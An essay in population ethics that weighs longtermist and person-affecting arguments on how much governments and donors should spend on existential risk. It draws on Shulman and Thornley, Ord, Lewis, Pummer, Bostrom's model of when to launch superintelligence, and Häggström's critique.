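The interests of people now alive may be reason enough for a government to act, and Shulman and Thornley advise against adding the value of future generations to the case. They say that the best-known longtermist argument, on which the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, "overshoots".

Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives, as in the earlier version of Parfit's example. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save a million future lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives would be worth $7 trillion, more than a fifth of America's annual GDP. If only the 330 million Americans now alive count, the same cut would save 330 lives, worth about $2.3 billion.

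A government that used the first figure would have reason to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might build permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut things like Social Security, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could sustain such a policy, and that there are moral objections to imposing it anyway.

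This resembles Holt's worry that Ord's reasoning has no stopping point. Ord has replied directly to Shulman and Thornley that many people who think all lives matter equally, regardless of race or birthplace, also think there are limits to the sacrifices morality can demand. They may think there are stricter limits on what we can force other people to give up. Ord sees no reason why someone who gives equal weight to future lives can't accept the same limits. A longtermist might also be uncertain about morality, value political pluralism, or notice that voters would reject a proposal.

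Ord's own proposals are modest. He says the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its gross product on existential risk, and suggests raising this at least a hundredfold, with perhaps 1% as a longer-term target. He compares this with the $400 billion package, which he says is 2% of a year's American GDP. But the package would be spread over ten years, so the annual share is about 0.2%.

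Thornley accepts that some longtermist arguments do not demand too much spending, but replies that they don't establish when a government should stop. An official with a billion dollars needs to know how large a reduction in risk would justify spending it. Neither a duty to past generations nor a general limit on sacrifice determines that figure.

I think both sides are right about something here, but they are answering different questions.

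Ord shows that a longtermist can consistently refuse to impose extreme sacrifices, while Thornley wants a rule for setting budgets. Ord's 1% is a sensible target, but he does not derive it from the value of the future. Cost-benefit analysis gives a rule, though its precision depends on guesses such as the 0.1-point figure.

### What the living would leave unfunded

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis. Many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save lives in the near term, so the government would fund them anyway. Further spending would achieve less, partly because each precaution leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer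 research halves the first chance, the total falls to 0.5%. If early detection then halves the second, the total falls by only another 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if early detection were the only precaution.

The arithmetic is right, but it may not reassure a longtermist. If a trillion lives are at stake, 0.25 percentage points of risk are worth 2.5 billion lives in expectation. A policy can therefore remove almost as much risk as a longtermist wants and still leave an enormous loss by longtermist standards.

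The gap is clearest for what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people now alive. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Suppose a refuge would save 10,000 people in a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. It would save 100 lives in expectation, worth $700 million at $7 million each. If everyone else would die and the survivors would have a trillion descendants, the refuge would add another 10 billion expected lives on the total view. At a cost of $5 billion, the refuge would not be worth building for the sake of people now alive, but it easily would be on the total view.

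Some refuges would do better on the first test. Unlike a sealed bunker, an island country that prepared to feed itself through a nuclear winter would protect its whole population as well as humanity's future.

Shulman and Thornley's remedy is to count what citizens would pay for moral reasons, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when governments act against their moral commitments. The Justice Department has set some precedent by considering what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

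A presentist can accept this proposal without agreeing that a missing future life is a loss, since the money reflects the preferences of people now alive. But the proposal makes humanity's survival depend on how much the living happen to care about it. If the person-affecting objection persuaded most voters, many might offer nothing, and the budget for refuges would shrink.

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept that result. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more, but should not lobby the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. If they did, people might reasonably fear that longtermists would use political power to impose burdens on them, and refuse to cooperate at all.

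### How much people care about extinction

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists might persuade the public, and cite as evidence an experiment based on Parfit's two wars. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes from best to worst in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

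As Parfit had predicted, only a minority (23%) did so without further prompting. The figure rose to 50% among participants who read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and to 77% among those who read that this future would be far better than the present. In an American sample, the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

Another version resembles the case Ord mentions of extinction without early deaths. In this version the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and 47% of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that thinking about billions of deaths had distracted participants from the loss of the future. But the American figure was only 29%, and the difference from the unprompted group was not statistically significant.

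These results do not show that most people accept Ord's extra premise. In the description of the wonderful future, participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which someone might regret without believing that additional happy lives make the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked a separate American sample directly about that belief, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

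The experimenters also did not ask anyone for money. Coleman and colleagues came closer by asking Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction. The median answer was 11%, far more than Ord proposes. But when another American sample ranked eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It ranked ahead of preventing car crashes, for which the government already puts a monetary value on each life saved.

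## Where concern for existing people leads: other causes and the AI case

Shulman and Thornley's result, that the benefits to people now alive justify the cost of preventing catastrophes, settles whether a government's spending on prevention is worthwhile. A donor usually faces the harder question of whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. On the total view, the trillion future people make both questions easy to answer. On a person-affecting view, prevention can be worth its cost without being the best use of a donor's money.

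Theron Pummer, in *How Important Is Population Ethics?*, gives cases that show when presentists and defenders of the total view would choose differently. Suppose we can either save 100 million people from malaria, with near certainty, or avert a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With 7 billion people alive, averting the war saves 700 million of them in expectation. Both would avert the war, though they disagree about how much is at stake. If the threat is instead a bioterrorist attack with a 1% chance of killing everyone, averting it saves only 70 million living people in expectation. The presentist would then save the people from malaria, while the defender of the total view would still prevent extinction.

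A presentist, who counts only existing people, switches to favoring extinction prevention when the chance of extinction reaches 100 million divided by 7 billion, or about 1.4%. If a trillion future people also count, the switch comes at about 0.01%. The two views differ whenever the chance is between those figures.

Pummer also compares deworming pills, which would improve the lives of 100 million living people by 10%, with a climate policy that would do the same for 100 billion future people. As in the pollution case, the policy would change who is born, so a strict person-affecting view favours the pills, while a wide view would favour the climate policy.

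### A good buy but not the best

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated the cost of saving a year of life among people already alive by reducing extinction risk. There were 7.6 billion people, with an average of 32.5 years left to live, so extinction would have meant the loss of 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk.

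A hundredth of one in 10,000 is one in a million, which is worth 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each. Lewis gets a slightly larger benefit, 330,000 years, but his model allows for uncertainty about the inputs and gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is probably higher than simple division would give because the money achieves very little in some of the simulated cases, which makes each year of life in those cases very expensive.

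A price of $9,200 per year of life is cheap by the standards of a rich government, since spreading a $7 million value of a statistical life over 32.5 years gives about $215,000 a year. The best charities charge far less. The malaria charity in Thornley's example gives a child 70 more years for $4,500, or about $64 a year. Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk is a good buy on a person-affecting view but probably not the best one.

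Readers who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Lewis had set the risk too low. One of them supposed that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of this risk. That would cost $125 per life saved, far cheaper than the malaria charity. This reader assumed that spending the $1 billion once would protect people for 50 years, whereas Lewis assumed it would have to be spent every year. Neither figure has much evidence behind it, and the disagreement is not about population ethics.

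Other readers pointed out that Lewis had left out smaller catastrophes. Work that prevents an engineered pandemic from killing everyone should also help against one that would kill 100 million, and the smaller disaster is much more likely. One reader thought that counting this benefit might raise the value of the work tenfold. Another complained that the estimate ignored animals, since extinction would also end factory farming. Lewis replied that human extinction might increase the number of wild animals, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.

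The estimate also depends on when the money is spent. For a presentist, preventing extinction in ten years' time is worth less than preventing it today, because some people alive today will have died and the children who replace them do not count. Lewis avoids this problem by considering only one year. An estimate that multiplies a century's risk by today's population would be too high, since few people now alive will still be living when the century ends.

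Shulman and Thornley's more recent figures support the same conclusion as his. At $4,500 a life, saving 100 million people costs $450 billion. For a presentist, spending that money on extinction risk would have to cut the risk by about 1.25 percentage points to do as much good, since 8 billion people are now alive. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion package to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The best items in the package could still beat the malaria charity, because the first billion dollars probably achieves much more than the last. But a presentist would have to find those items, and could not assume that extinction risk comes first.

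### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

So far, the only cost of reducing extinction risk has been money. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a case in which people would also lose years of life. His earlier papers did much to found longtermism, but here he counts only existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might kill everyone, but it might also cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

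His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Let *p* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. If people can expect 40 more years without it and 1,400 with it, launching raises their life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 40-year figure is the world's life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that level, people would live another 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

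The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on this second number. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom allows for this in a later model, using a standard formula from economics. With the setting he uses, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, which lowers the limit in the simple model only to 93%.

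Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long it would be worth waiting for AI to become safer. In this model people face a constant death rate *m*₀ before launch (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Safety research reduces the remaining risk at a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is highest if we launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

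Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of what remains each year. The best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Another year of research would lower it by about 1.6 points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing a 68% chance of a very long life, and this cancels the gain. For the same starting risk, the formula gives these results:

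| Remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile when research is very slow, and very fast research is soon finished.

The constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. A rate of 1/40 means that 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but the real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Both are consistent with an average of about 40 years left, because most real deaths come later, when today's young people are old. With realistic death rates, the losses from the first years of waiting would be less than a third of those in the model, and many of the best delays would be longer.

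### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom does not recommend launching as soon as possible. In a more detailed model, he separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then increasingly slow.

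The best strategy in many of these scenarios is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests during the pause can show how dangerous the system is, how long the pause lasts should depend on the results. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

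A defender of the total view could agree about the late pause, since a year of delay is most valuable when it adds the most safety, but would disagree about how long to keep waiting. Each year of delay deprives about 62 million living people of their chance of a much longer life, while cutting extinction risk by one percentage point gives that chance to 80 million. If only the living count, a year's delay therefore has to cut the risk by about 0.8 points to be worthwhile, but a cut of about 0.006 points is enough if a trillion future people count equally. Bostrom himself notes that in 2003 he found that very long delays could, in theory, be best once future generations count.

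The person-affecting objection therefore lowers the priority of preventing extinction, and here it can also imply that we should take a large risk of extinction that Ord would want us to avoid.

### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom has told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that studying the components separately is helpful. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

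The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, sees this as an escape clause. He accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey, in which someone benefits from a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The accusation is only partly fair, because the paper states its restriction to existing people in the abstract, the introduction and the start of the conclusion. But some of its most quotable lines, such as the comparison with surgery, omit the restriction, and an official who read them out of context could easily miss it.

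Häggström's point about consent is more damaging. Unlike a patient who chooses surgery, whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone else's life too. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. A presentist can agree, because the people who have not consented are alive now. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that one can work out what serves people's interests without deciding who should make the choice. But a surgeon who has worked out that an operation would serve a patient's interests still needs the patient's consent.

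Another reply uses a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On this reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the other 3%. Hardly anyone would accept the second deal, even if a fair lottery picked the survivors. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse, since the second leaves survivors who could rebuild.

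Bostrom responds that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the lottery leaves people with very unequal lives. These distinctions are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy is not all that matters, even among the living. Something like Ord's extra premise is needed to claim that the first deal is worse, but not to claim that the second is monstrous.

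Critics also object that, besides long and happy lives, existing people want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for family: grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may prefer to hurry for their parents' sake, and he expects the two roughly to cancel out. He does not count people's concern for generations not yet born, which Häggström reports having. A presentist could count it, as Shulman and Thornley count what citizens would pay for humanity's long-term prospects.

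How much difference this makes depends on how strong the concern is. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 extra years of her own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody builds superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 1,440 years to her (40 for her own life and 1,400 for humanity's survival), and a successful launch is worth 2,800 (1,400 for each). She should accept a risk of up to 49%. To refuse a risk of just over 10%, she would have to value humanity's survival at about 12,200 years, almost nine times the length of the life a successful launch would give her. Few people would say they value it that much, though many would refuse the gamble, perhaps because they value a 1,400-year life far less than the model assumes. Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

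The model also leaves out some outcomes. Superintelligence could leave people alive in permanent servitude, which a presentist has good reason to fear. Medicine could also slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom finds that this could make much longer delays worthwhile. If we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of us would still be alive. So someone who accepts his whole framework might do better to fund research on ageing than to speed up AI.

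### Ord's argument from moral uncertainty

Few people are certain which view of population ethics is right, and Ord does not claim to be. In *The Precipice* he argues that the case for protecting humanity does not need certainty, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If we work hard to protect the future when we had little duty to, we waste resources that could have gone to other good causes, but if we neglect a real duty to protect it, we fail irreversibly in what may be our greatest responsibility.

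Pummer's bioterrorism case shows how powerful this reasoning is. Preventing malaria saves 100 million people, while averting the attack saves an expected 70 million living people. On the total view, averting the attack also saves an expected 10 billion future lives (1% of a trillion). Someone who is 90% confident in presentism and 10% confident in the total view could weight those future lives by 10%, which gives 1 billion and strongly favours averting the attack. Even 0.3% confidence in the total view would be enough. For superintelligence, 10% confidence in the total view lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay from 0.8 percentage points to about 0.06.

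Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that this is a general pattern. They assume that we should rank options by expected moral value, which weights each theory's ranking by how likely the theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. In one case, an action would make the present generation slightly better off but create some risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while the benefit to the present generation stays the same. However little confidence we have in the total view, it eventually determines which option ranks higher.

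This method needs a common scale for the theories. Greaves and Ord suggest that presentism and the total view could share one, because both seem to give a unit of wellbeing the same value and differ only in whose wellbeing counts. That is plausible for presentism, but their result does not cover theories on which some outcomes cannot be ranked or the rankings are circular. Mogensen's defence of neutrality relies on outcomes that cannot be ranked, and Thomas's hard views can produce circular rankings when they compare options in pairs. The result therefore applies most clearly to the person-affecting views that were already easiest to criticize.

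It is also suspicious that a theory can win under this method by assigning higher stakes. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take their result as a reason to reject the method. They consider a "hysterical" version of a theory, on which everything matters a million times more, and reply that we should have very little confidence in it. The total view is harder to dismiss this way because its stakes come from the number of people, not an arbitrary multiplier.

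But on other serious views, the stakes also grow with the population. In the earlier example of a thousand future people, ten had lives at −20 and the rest had lives at +50. Someone who thinks suffering matters a thousand times as much as happiness would count the bad lives as −200,000 and the good ones as +49,500. If the population were a billion times larger, even more would be at stake on this view than on the total view, but extinction would be the better outcome. So if large stakes can outweigh low confidence in a view, they can support extinction as well as its prevention.

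The alternatives also have problems. We could act on whichever theory we find most likely, but someone who spreads her confidence over many theories might end up following one she thinks is 90% likely to be wrong. We could instead imagine a parliament where each theory has seats in proportion to its probability, so that an unlikely theory has some influence without always getting its way. Lewis suggests that reducing extinction risk would do fairly well in such a parliament, because even the person-affecting members would consider it a good use of money. They would be less helpful to Ord in a vote on superintelligence, because they might want to launch it while the risk was still high.

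Ord's argument in the book requires only that we find a duty to the future plausible, which is more modest than a rule that the largest stakes always win. He answers people who fear that the future will be bad by arguing that our descendants will know far more than we do about whether humanity's survival is a good thing, so we should keep going at least until they can find out. This is a good reason not to make an irreversible choice in ignorance, though it relies on later generations being free to act on what they learn.
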